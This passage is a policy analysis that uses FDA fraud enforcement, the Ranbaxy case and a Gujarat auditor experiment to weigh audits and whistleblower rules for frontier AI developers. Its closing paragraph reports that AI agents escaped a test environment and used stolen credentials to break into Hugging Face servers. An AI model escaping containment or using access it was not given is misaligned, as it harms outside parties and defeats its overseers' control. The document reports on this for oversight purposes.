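In July 1988 a subcommittee of the House of Representatives began investigating generic drug makers. By mid-1991, investigators had found that four FDA employees had accepted illegal payments from companies and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications, according to the FDA's *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities* (1991). Every company that had paid FDA staff had also submitted fraudulent data, and when the agency found fraud or discrepancies in one of a company's applications, it usually found more in the others. The FDA's *Fraud, Untrue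 Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991) gives this pattern as the reason for checking applications beyond those already known to be false.

Until Congress passed the Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992, the FDA had no power to ban dishonest companies from applying for drug approval. Under the Act, the FDA must debar a company convicted of a federal felony connected with developing a generic drug or getting it approved. A first debarment lasts one to ten years, during which the company cannot submit generic drug applications. People convicted of such felonies are normally barred for life from working for any company with a drug application.

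In practice the FDA has debarred people. Its lists of current and expired debarments under the drug law contain no companies. This is probably partly because debarment requires a felony conviction, and a company can negotiate over which offenses it admits. Prosecutors may also hesitate to seek a conviction that would shut a large drug supplier out of the market.

### How a pattern of false data stalls other applications

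The 1991 policy, now called the Application Integrity Policy, doesn't require a conviction. It starts with a "wrongful act", which the staff procedures in the FDA's *Application Integrity Policy* define as any act that may subvert the integrity of the review. Such acts include bribes, fraudulent applications and untrue statements of material fact. Untrue statements expressly include omissions, and can occur in letters or telephone calls as well as in formal applications.

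Drug companies asked the FDA to limit the policy to deliberate fraud, but it refused. The policy can also cover a pattern of errors caused by incompetence, negligence or poor procedures, because a reviewer can't rely on that data either. California's ban on false statements about AI risks excuses statements that were honest and reasonable. The FDA has less need for such an exception because its policy leads first to a check on the data, whereas breaking California's ban can lead straight to a fine. A company that makes an isolated, innocent mistake may still be able to correct its application.

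The agency generally needs evidence of a pattern or practice of wrongful acts that raises a significant question about whether the data are reliable before it invokes the policy. A pattern means more than one instance. Staff usually handle a problem confined to one application through the ordinary review, unless it suggests a wider failure, such as untrained or untrustworthy personnel. Once invoked, the policy can cover one application, every application from a particular factory, or everything the company has submitted.

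The agency next stops its scientific review of the affected applications and begins a validity assessment. It investigates how far the wrongful acts extended, inspects the company, and examines the company's audit of its own data. The company has no right to a hearing before the review stops. The FDA argues that stopping the review is not a penalty, because it only keeps reviewers from wasting time on data that may be worthless.

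For a company with many products in development, the suspension can still cost more than a fine. Suppose a company has 20 applications pending from one laboratory, each of which would bring in $10 million a year once approved, and inspectors find backdated tests in two of them. A two-year suspension of all 20 would cost the company $400 million in revenue, although the agency has found false data in only two. The cost grows with the number of pending applications, so a company with none loses little from the suspension itself, though the agency can also move to withdraw approvals it has already granted.

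The policy also shifts the burden of proof. Ordinarily, the FDA must find a reason to distrust an application that looks sound, but under the policy the company must show that its data are reliable before the review can resume. This suits a regulator that has less access to the facts than the company, but it works only because the company needs the regulator's decision. California's Office of Emergency Services doesn't approve AI models, so it has no review to suspend when it doubts a report about one.

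#### The way back

To return to normal review, the company must cooperate with investigators and identify everyone who may have been involved. It must remove these people from authority over matters the FDA regulates, but it doesn't have to dismiss them. It must also search for all other wrongful acts with the help of a qualified outside consultant, who must be free to conduct an independent audit. Any report the consultant gives the company should go to the FDA at the same time.

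The agency treats this audit as a supplement to its own investigation and will not accept the consultant's findings unchecked. One commenter on the draft policy had cited a case in which a consultant missed false statements.

The company then writes a corrective plan covering training, ethics, record-keeping and discipline, and its chief executive or another top official signs it. FDA inspectors return to check whether the company has carried out the plan. If an application contained fraudulent data, the company must ordinarily submit a new application instead of just replacing the bad figures. The new application must identify what was false in the old one, and a top official must certify that the new one is true. The agency lifts the policy from all the affected applications at once or from none, which gives the company a reason to fix its whole operation and not only the problems affecting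 its most profitable drugs.

The policy does little to encourage companies to confess. One commenter objected that a company that discovered its own fraud, and thought the FDA unlikely to find it, would have no incentive to come forward. The agency agreed that the issue was important but said it belonged in a broader policy on civil and criminal penalties. It also refused to let cooperative companies keep approvals based on fraudulent data. Kaplow and Shavell's model supports the commenter's objection, but the FDA had a good reason not to offer the usual lighter penalty for confessing. A regulator can reduce a fine in return for a confession, but the drug would still not have been properly tested.

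### Comparing the report with the raw records

False reports can look exactly like true ones, so FDA inspectors check reports against the records that the laboratory made during testing. This makes fraud harder because a forger has to make all the records agree. Suppose a company states in its application that tablets kept in a warm, humid chamber still had 98% of their strength after six months. The inspector can ask for the logbook showing when the tablets went into the chamber, the file saved by the instrument that measured them, and proof that the analyst who signed the result was at work that day.

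Much laboratory equipment also keeps an audit trail, an automatic, time-stamped log of every result that someone creates, changes or deletes. If the application reports one passing test but the audit trail shows three earlier failures, the inspector has found an omission that the application alone would not reveal.

The FDA's standard for such records is ALCOA: attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. The examples of breaches in this table all concern the tablet test.

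| Requirement | Meaning | Example of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record shows who did the work and when | The supervisor who signed was away that day |
| Legible | People can read it for as long as the company must keep it | Correction fluid covers the first result |
| Contemporaneous | Someone recorded the work while doing it | An analyst filled in the logbook months later |
| Original | It is the first record or a verified copy | Only a typed summary survives |
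| Accurate | It matches what happened | The tablets were in a refrigerator, not the chamber |

Eban visited Celsis Analytical Services, a contract laboratory in New Jersey, to see how this works in practice. Analysts there write results in black ink and reviewers check them in red. The laboratory bans correction fluid and never discards data, and declaring a result invalid always triggers an inquiry. AI developers would have to keep similarly detailed records of their capability tests before an inspector could check them in this way.

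Statistics can reveal forged data even when the paperwork is in order. Two batches of the same drug from the same plant will give slightly different results, so perfect agreement is suspicious. In 2004, Kathy Spreen, a senior employee at the drug maker Ranbaxy, noticed that the graph of one product's concentration in the blood matched the brand-name drug's exactly. A second product matched just as well. Spreen repeatedly asked colleagues in India for the underlying data but never received them.

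### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy was India's largest drug maker and the first foreign company to sell generics in the United States. In August 2004 its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked an engineer named Dinesh Thakur to compare what the company had told regulators around the world with its actual data. Eban, who drew on more than 1,000 confidential company documents, reports that only 8 of 163 products approved in Brazil since 2000 had been fully and accurately tested. Later that year, Kumar told a board committee that the company had fabricated data for more than 200 products in over 40 countries. The directors did not give him authority to fix the problem, and he resigned within two days.

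Thakur left Ranbaxy in April 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August. Ten days after FDA staff discussed his allegations with him by telephone, the agency announced that it had approved another Ranbaxy drug, a treatment for children with AIDS. An official said that the approval predated Thakur's report and that only proof of fraud could reverse it.

FDA staff responded to the report by requesting urgent inspections in October 2005. But the agency followed its usual practice for foreign factories and gave Ranbaxy almost three months' notice. In January 2006, Thakur warned that senior managers had moved into the plants to produce the documents that inspectors might want.

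Inspectors spent five days at Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant in February 2006. The company had had three months to prepare, but the inspectors still found that staff routinely discarded raw data, and that the chambers for testing shelf life held stray samples with no logbooks to identify them. An inspection of the same plant in December 2004 had found nothing wrong. Conditions may have changed, since Ranbaxy had started moving production there from another plant, but the inspectors in 2006 also knew from Thakur what to look for.

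In June 2006 the FDA said it would not consider new applications for drugs made at the plant until Ranbaxy showed it had corrected the problems. Drugs already on the market remained on sale, and the company could still seek approval for products from other sites. Federal agents searched its US headquarters in February 2007.

Ranbaxy had meanwhile hired the consulting firm Parexel to audit its operations, and claimed that the audits were confidential. In July 2008 the government asked a court to order the company to hand them over. The EPA had feared that audit privilege would lead to this situation. The FDA's 1991 policy avoids the problem by asking for the consultant's reports as they are written, but the agency had not yet invoked it against Ranbaxy.

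In September 2008, the FDA barred imports of 30 Ranbaxy drugs, 11 of which it had approved after Thakur first made contact. On 25 February 2009, three and a half years after that contact, the FDA (2009) announced that Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant had falsified data in approved and pending applications, and it invoked the Application Integrity Policy. According to Ghose's *Ranbaxy falsified drug data*, the agency found that the company had refrigerated drugs it claimed to have tested at room temperature. Cold slows the breakdown of most drugs, so the results would tend to overstate their shelf life.

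#### Whether the drugs were unsafe

The FDA said in 2009 that it had no evidence that the drugs failed to meet their quality specifications and had identified no health risks from Ranbaxy products on the market. It advised patients to keep taking them. The agency had tested close to 100 samples during the investigation, so the statement had some basis.

The statement does not fit what the agency had found about Sotret, Ranbaxy's acne drug. FDA tests in 2006 showed that Sotret broke down well before its expiry date. At the time, Ranbaxy blamed the agency's testing method, but in 2013 it admitted that Sotret was one of the adulterated drugs it had sold. This doesn't show that any patient was harmed, but harm from a weak drug is hard to detect because a patient who fails to recover may seem to have a stubborn illness. David Nelson, a congressional investigator, told Eban that all of the roughly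 eight FDA inspectors who went to India said they would never take a Ranbaxy drug.

#### The Lipitor approval

The policy covered only applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib. Ranbaxy held the right to sell the first generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug that tens of millions of Americans took. Its application had originally relied on data from that plant, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The FDA let the company move production to a factory in the United States and approved the drug in November 2011. Sales reached $600 million in the first six months. A year after the approval, Ranbaxy recalled millions of the pills because some contained tiny glass particles.

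The FDA defended the approval by saying that it must judge applications facility by facility, and that the false data came from other plants. But the 1991 policy allows it to cover all of a company's applications when the wrongful acts cast doubt on all of them, and Kumar's presentation to the board described fabrication across the whole business. The FDA also gave up its strongest bargaining position by approving the drug before the company had settled the case. The approval did give patients and insurers a cheaper drug, and the agency could point to a US factory that was not under investigation.

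#### Settlement and award

Two months later, in January 2012, Ranbaxy accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* states that the company had backdated tests and submitted results for samples that did not exist. The decree required Ranbaxy to hire an outside expert to audit the affected plants and applications, and withdraw every application found to contain false data. The company also had to create an Office of Data Reliability to audit new applications before submission, according to PharmTech (2012). It gave up any exclusive selling period on three pending generics and risked losing it on five more, but kept it for Lipitor. *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations* (Gaffney, 2012) reports that by August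 the company had asked the FDA to withdraw 27 approvals or applications.

On 13 May 2013, Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, including four counts of knowingly making false statements to the FDA. It admitted that staff had run some shelf-life tests on the same day or within a few days of each other instead of months apart, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. The company agreed to pay $500 million, and prosecutors charged no executives. Skadden's *Takeaways From Largest Drug Safety Settlement* (2013) divides the payment into a $130 million criminal fine, $20 million in forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims by the federal government and the states.

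Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21% of the federal government's share of the civil settlement. The award came under a law that lets private people sue on the government's behalf when someone has defrauded it, in this case by selling substandard drugs to public health programs. The award can't explain why Thakur first wrote to the FDA. By Thakur's own account to Eban, Thakur had no idea what a whistleblower was until finding a lawyer almost two years later, in 2007. But the prospect of an award may have helped Thakur continue through a case that took nearly eight years, despite fears for the family's safety in India.

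The problems continued after the settlement. The FDA used its powers under the decree to stop two more Ranbaxy plants in India from supplying the US market, Mohali in September 2013 and Toansa in January 2014. The FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma* also records a letter about non-compliance at Mohali in May 2023, eight years after Sun Pharma completed its purchase of Ranbaxy.

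### A powerful policy that the agency seldom uses

The FDA has rarely invoked the Application Integrity Policy. Ghose reported in 2009 that 12 companies had been subject to it since the early 1990s. That figure probably covers only drug makers, because the trade magazine MDDI (2005) counted nine medical device makers on the list in September 2005. The FDA's *Application Integrity Policy List* now contains 11 companies, five of which the agency believes are out of business. The FDA last added a company in October 2011.

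Suspensions can last for years. The list's revision history gives both entry and removal dates for four companies. Diagnostic Products Corporation stayed on the list for 18 months, PLUS Orthopedics for about three and a half years, Applied Biotech for more than five and Hill Dermaceuticals for ten. Paonta Sahib has been on it since 2009. The prospect of years without a new approval gives companies a strong reason to avoid the list, but it may also make officials reluctant to add them.

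The policy remains in force. The FDA's *SOPP 8001.2* (2025), a staff procedure that took effect in October 2025, covers how reviewers check the list. No names have been added since 2011. Companies may have become more honest, the agency may catch fewer dishonest ones, or it may now handle false data by other means. The recent cases of fabricated laboratory data favor the last explanation.

#### Shortages and distant factories

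Part of the reluctance comes from patients' need for the drugs. The policy lets the FDA continue reviewing an application if the product is medically necessary, if one company is the sole supplier, or if other makers can't produce enough. The agency has faced the same conflict over import bans. *Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (Hwang, 2025) found that over a dozen years the FDA granted exemptions for drugs from at least 22 foreign factories that had violated critical manufacturing standards. After inspectors described a "cascade of failure" at one plant in 2022, the FDA banned the plant's products, then exempted more than 20 of them.

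Such exemptions may be right in individual cases, because a patient may be worse off without a drug than with one from a poor factory. But they also reward companies for becoming hard to replace, since a supplier that knows the regulator can't do without it has less to fear from being caught.

Distance also makes false data harder to detect. US regulators inspected 40% of domestic drug plants in 2009 but only 11% of foreign ones, according to a Government Accountability Office report that Eban cites. Domestic inspections were unannounced and could last up to six weeks, while foreign plants often had weeks of notice and inspectors might stay less than a week. The FDA has since increased foreign inspections.

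Regulators can also test the product instead of checking the paperwork. About 90% of US prescriptions are for generics, and until recently the FDA tested only periodic samples of drugs. *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns* (Roy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency announced plans to test more drugs for impurities and other defects. The agency can check a company's claims by testing pills from a pharmacy, without entering the company's factory or warning it first.

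### One laboratory, many applicants

After the scandal of the 1980s, the FDA required generic drug makers to have an independent firm compare their products with the brand-name versions, so the company that most wanted a good result no longer ran the test. The requirement also made many applicants dependent on the same contract laboratories, some of which have supplied false data.

When the FDA rejected studies from two contract research firms, Synchron and Panexcell, between 100 and 200 generic applications lost their status as proven substitutes for the brand-name drug, according to Citeline's *More Than 100 Applications Lost Equivalence Rating Thanks To Allegedly Falsified Data*. In its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*, the FDA told the affected companies to repeat elsewhere any studies their approvals depended on.

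In a similar later case, the agency analyzed results from several applications and found unexplained anomalies that indicated falsification in data from Synapse Labs, in Pune, India. It wrote to the laboratory in February 2024 and rejected all its studies that June, according to the FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024).

The FDA noticed that skin-sample results from several studies at Raptim Research, near Mumbai, were so similar that coincidence was unlikely. *FDA tells research company to redo studies* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that the agency suspected the laboratory of reusing data from a single donor. The FDA (2025) concluded that Raptim had falsified data. It rejected the company's laboratory studies of this kind, but it judges its studies on human volunteers case by case. Inspections related to Raptim's data had begun in 2019, so the process took about six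 years.

Medical devices have the same weakness. The FDA concluded from data analysis that Mid-Link, a Chinese testing company, had copied results from another study or invented them. The agency sent Mid-Link a warning letter in September 2024 and two more letters, the last in February 2025, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists. The FDA now rejects everything from Mid-Link until the company fixes the problems. By May 2025 the FDA had taken similar action against a second Chinese laboratory, SDWH.

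These cases apply the main idea of the 1991 policy, that a pattern of false data casts doubt on the rest, without putting anyone on the policy's list. No single applicant could have seen that its results matched a competitor's, but the FDA could, because it held both sets and because applicants submit detailed measurements. A regulator that received one-paragraph summaries of AI evaluations, which is all that California's law clearly requires, could not detect copying between them.

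The penalty is milder than a suspension and falls on different companies. A generic that relied on Synapse's studies keeps its approval, and doctors can still prescribe it, but the FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists automatically substitute it for the brand-name drug. The generic's maker had 30 days to present a plan either to repeat the study within about a year or to withdraw the product. Keeping the approval avoids sudden shortages, and the loss of automatic substitution puts pressure on the maker because generics get much of their business that way.

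The makers may have known nothing about the fraud, but having to pay for new studies gives them a reason to check a laboratory before hiring it. The agency has also repeatedly told device companies to review outside data carefully. The public gets less help, because the FDA generally can't disclose which laboratory tested which drug. Patients can only look up whether a product has the lower rating, which many drugs have for unrelated reasons.

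In both the Synapse and Raptim cases, the FDA said it had found no sign of safety problems in the drugs on sale. As with Ranbaxy, this reassurance is limited because it rests largely on reports of side effects and treatment failures from patients and doctors, who would have trouble noticing a copy that worked slightly less well than the original.

An independent laboratory also has a reason to please the applicant, because the applicant chooses and pays it. Experiments have found that this arrangement can distort what auditors report.

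## Outside auditors and employees as checks

The drug companies that relied on false laboratory data had chosen and paid the laboratories themselves. AI developers will hire outside auditors in much the same way, in Illinois and under the federal accord. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors of some factories and left the old system in place for others.

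### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. An experiment later studied one category of these factories, in which each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent their report to the factory and the state's Pollution Control Board.

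The system had several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 factories a year. No firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification.

Even so, the regulators, auditors and factories all thought the audits were unreliable, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. A factory could shop around for a lenient auditor, and an honest auditor risked losing customers.

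The experiment covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly put 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- **Assignment:** the researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- **Payment:** auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
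- **Re-checks:** staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- **Pay for accuracy:** in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some factories still under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were.

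#### What the re-checks found

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for suspended particles, such as soot and dust. They placed 73% just below it, between 75% and 100% of the permitted level. In the re-checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory complied.

The new rules cut such false readings by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some false reporting persisted. Auditors under the new rules still placed 39% of factories just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

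About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary across factories.) The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. A few extreme readings under the old rules enlarged the average effect, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped those readings.

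The Board's penalties probably explain why only the dirtiest plants responded. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when a factory exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases when the excess was under one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed the behavior of factories that expected the regulator to act on the results. An AI regulator that receives honest audits but has little power to respond should expect less change in developers' behavior.

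#### Which change mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings if nobody re-checked them, and could still win business through a reputation for leniency if an outsider didn't assign the auditors.

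The evidence on two of the changes is weaker because the researchers did not randomize their timing, so other causes are possible. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, and firms that had recently been re-checked became more accurate at factories under the old rules.

The experiment lasted only two years, perhaps too short a time for auditors and re-checkers to start colluding. The new rules also didn't lead more factories to submit audits. About three in ten filed nothing under either system, although some of these had closed or did not have to file. The researchers tentatively estimated that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits.

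### Auditors for AI developers

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates also wanted audits in California and New York, but the requirement was dropped from both laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The table compares Gujarat's two systems with the Illinois audit in the Senate's version of the bill and with the dated commitments under the federal accord.

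| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Illinois, from 2028 | Federal accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Researchers, at random | Developer | Developer |
| Who pays | Factory | Central pool, at a flat rate | Developer, but not according to the result | Not specified |
| What access the auditor gets | Three arranged visits a year | Three arranged visits a year | All materials "reasonably necessary" | Not specified |
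| Who sees the report | Factory and regulator | Factory and regulator | Developer; the state and public get a redacted copy | Not specified |
| Who checks the auditor | Regulator could withdraw certification but rarely examined reports closely | Engineering colleges re-measure 20% of readings | Nobody | Not specified |

#### Illinois

The Illinois rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make any payment depend on the findings. But the developer can hire a different auditor the following year, so an auditor that wants to keep a wealthy client has much the same reason to be lenient as the auditors in Gujarat had. Illinois also lacks two of Gujarat's original safeguards, state certification of auditors and a limit on how many consecutive years an auditor can work for the same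 client.

The Illinois General Assembly's text gives the auditor broad access, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act, but it doesn't mention interviewing employees or running the model. The developer may also require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and forbid copying or note-taking. These limits can protect trade secrets and stop dangerous information from leaking, but they also leave few records for anyone who later checks the auditor's work.

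The audit covers the developer's framework, its transparency reports, its summaries of internal-use risks, and the ban on false statements. It does not cover incident reporting, which is in a separate section of the Act, so the auditor does not have to look for incidents that the developer failed to report. However, Illinois will accept a federal law as a substitute for its own only if that law requires audits of incident reporting too.

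Because the developer writes the framework, passing an audit may be weak evidence that its model is safe. Suppose a framework promises four tests of whether a model can help make a virus. The auditor can confirm that all four were run and that the public summary matches the results, but it could find the developer compliant even if the tests were too weak to detect that ability. The audit would still make it much harder for the developer to leave out a bad result, which is an improvement on California's law.

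The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and to send the redacted copy to the state. The Act exempts unredacted copies in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests legislators expected the state to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through an investigation. But the Act doesn't give the state a right to an unredacted copy, and its penalty clause doesn't mention auditors who file false or careless reports.

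Illinois could adopt much of the Gujarat reform using powers close to those it already has. Large developers must pay the state's emergency management agency a share of the cost of administering the Act. Legislators could add auditors' fees to those payments and let the agency assign the auditors. A second team could re-check a sample of the work, for example by checking one in five of the test results an auditor had approved against the original logs.

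Randomly assigning a new auditor every year would be wasteful if each one needed months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing. The auditor could then keep using what it had learned about the company, and the company still couldn't dismiss it for an unwelcome report.

#### The federal accord

The companies in the voluntary accord set their 31 December deadline for hiring auditors only four weeks in advance, which left little time to find suitable ones.

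The dated commitments let each company decide how much to pay its auditor, what the auditor can see, and who reads the findings. An audit that only the company's board reads can help an honest company find its mistakes, but it gives the government no way to catch a dishonest one. A company that disliked its auditor's findings could also replace the auditor without breaking any of the commitments.

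### Proposals for stronger audits, and the shortage of auditors

Researchers have proposed audits that go further than either arrangement. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) describes options for checking whether a company follows its own framework, ranging from minimal to comprehensive. It acknowledges that such reviews cost money and can create security risks.

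*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to confidential information and defines four levels of assurance. These range from a time-limited audit of an AI system to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A regulator could use the level to judge how much to rely on a clean report. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, an auditor could find that the company "substantially complied" after either a two-week reading of documents or a six-month investigation.

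In its original form, SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have had the state license private organizations to certify AI models. Developers of certified models would have gained some protection from lawsuits, which would have given them a reason to volunteer. But developers could have chosen their certifier, and Gujarat's old rules show the risk of letting companies choose who checks them. The state could have revoked a certifier's license, but false reports were still common in Gujarat even though the Pollution Control Board had a similar power over auditors.

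The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a June 2026 discussion draft, puts transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection in the same subtitle.

A common objection to all these plans is that too few people are qualified to do the work. Illinois partly accepted this objection. According to My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, legislators moved the law's effective date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified what qualifications auditors need after Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and others raised concerns. Under the law as signed, most provisions start in 2027, but the audits start in 2028. MultiState estimates that the delay gives the AI safety community about a year and a half to build up expertise.

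The shortage of qualified auditors also threatens their independence. Many of the people who know how to test frontier models work for the developers, used to, or might want to. If only three firms can do an audit, a regulator that disqualifies one for poor work loses a third of its auditors. Having few competitors could help, because a large, reputable firm has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues think this incentive isn't enough without oversight, since even very concentrated US audit markets have failed to keep reporting reliable.

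The shortage of skilled auditors is a bigger problem for some audit tasks than for others. Judging whether a test could have drawn out a dangerous ability takes rare technical skill. Checking that a company ran every test it promised, kept the logs and reported all the results mostly takes patience, and ordinary auditors could learn to do it. Because this check would reveal many omissions, it is better to begin with simple audits than to have none.

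### Protection for employees who report

Employees may already know what a company has hidden from its auditor. California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not use a contract to stop them from reporting, or retaliate against them for reporting, a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Employees are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe what they report, even if it turns out to be wrong.

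The employee must report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. If the developer retaliates, the employee can sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing for legitimate reasons without the report. This burden of proof helps employees because the company controls most of the evidence about its motives.

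Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the employee on its investigation every month and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter, except any accused of wrongdoing. An employee on a five-person team may still be easy to identify, but the channel creates a dated record that senior managers knew of a problem. If the company later made a reassuring public statement, it would have difficulty claiming the Act's exception for honest and reasonable statements.

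SB 53's definition of a covered employee includes only staff responsible for handling safety incidents, so it may exclude an engineer who maintains computer systems and notices that someone has deleted test logs. The engineer could still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. SB 53 matters most for dangers that break no law, but it protects only safety staff from retaliation for reporting them.

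#### The other laws

Illinois uses almost the same wording and adds its emergency management agency to the authorities employees may contact. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists the internal reporting duties among the law's distinctive features, although the Senate's version closely follows California's reporting channel.

The Senate's version is weaker on enforcement. It doesn't list retaliation among the violations that bring a fine, and it creates no right for individuals to sue. An employee who lost a job in retaliation would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which the bill leaves in force. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, had no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on general labor law.

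The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report violations of the Act. The directive protects current and former employees, contractors and job applicants, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025.

### Paying people to come forward

None of the three state laws pays employees for reporting, though US law does so in other fields. The False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money recovered, usually 15% to 30%. Ranbaxy's whistleblower received an award under this act. Since 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has paid whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects in cases worth more than $1 million.

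*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%). In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills and whistleblowers can often win awards under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such awards were not available.

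That gap suggests that money persuades people to speak, though healthcare differs from other industries, and the study could include only frauds that someone eventually exposed. The study also shows why employees might want compensation. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result of speaking up.

Awards might also attract weak or invented claims. The SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. But receiving many bad tips doesn't mean that awards make the average case worse. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that stronger financial incentives led to more frivolous lawsuits.

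*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied the effects of court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain under the False Claims Act. When the incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, and the government joined a larger share of them. If most of the extra lawsuits had been weak, that share should have fallen. However, investigations also took longer, so the extra lawsuits still took up government time.

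The SEC's program may also deter misconduct. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) found that fraud fell at companies newly exposed to the awards, compared with companies whose employees could already earn awards under state laws.

#### What an award for AI employees would need

Copying the SEC's whistleblower award program into California's AI law would achieve almost nothing. The SEC pays awards only when penalties exceed $1 million, and California can collect at most $1 million for one violation. Without that threshold, a 30% award would still be at most $300,000, which might not replace a year's pay for a senior AI researcher who could no longer find work in the industry. By contrast, 10% of a $900 million European fine would be $90 million. An award program for AI would therefore need either larger fines or a separate fund.

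The False Claims Act would seldom help either, because the government usually loses no money when a developer hides a dangerous test result. The Act could apply if the developer lied to sell its model to a government agency.

Rules for whistleblower awards can discourage weak claims. The SEC pays only for information that leads to a successful case, and people who report anonymously must have a lawyer, who is unlikely to spend time on a hopeless claim. An employee who first reports internally has 120 days to go to the SEC and still be treated as having reported on the earlier date, so giving the company a chance to fix the problem doesn't hurt their claim to an award.

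Experts disagree about which AI models are dangerous, so an agency with few technical staff would struggle to judge an employee's claim that a model is unsafe. It could more easily check a claim that the company ran twelve tests in March and reported only eleven, especially if the employee knows where the missing result is. A program that paid only for evidence of false or missing reports would not require officials to settle scientific disputes.

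### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

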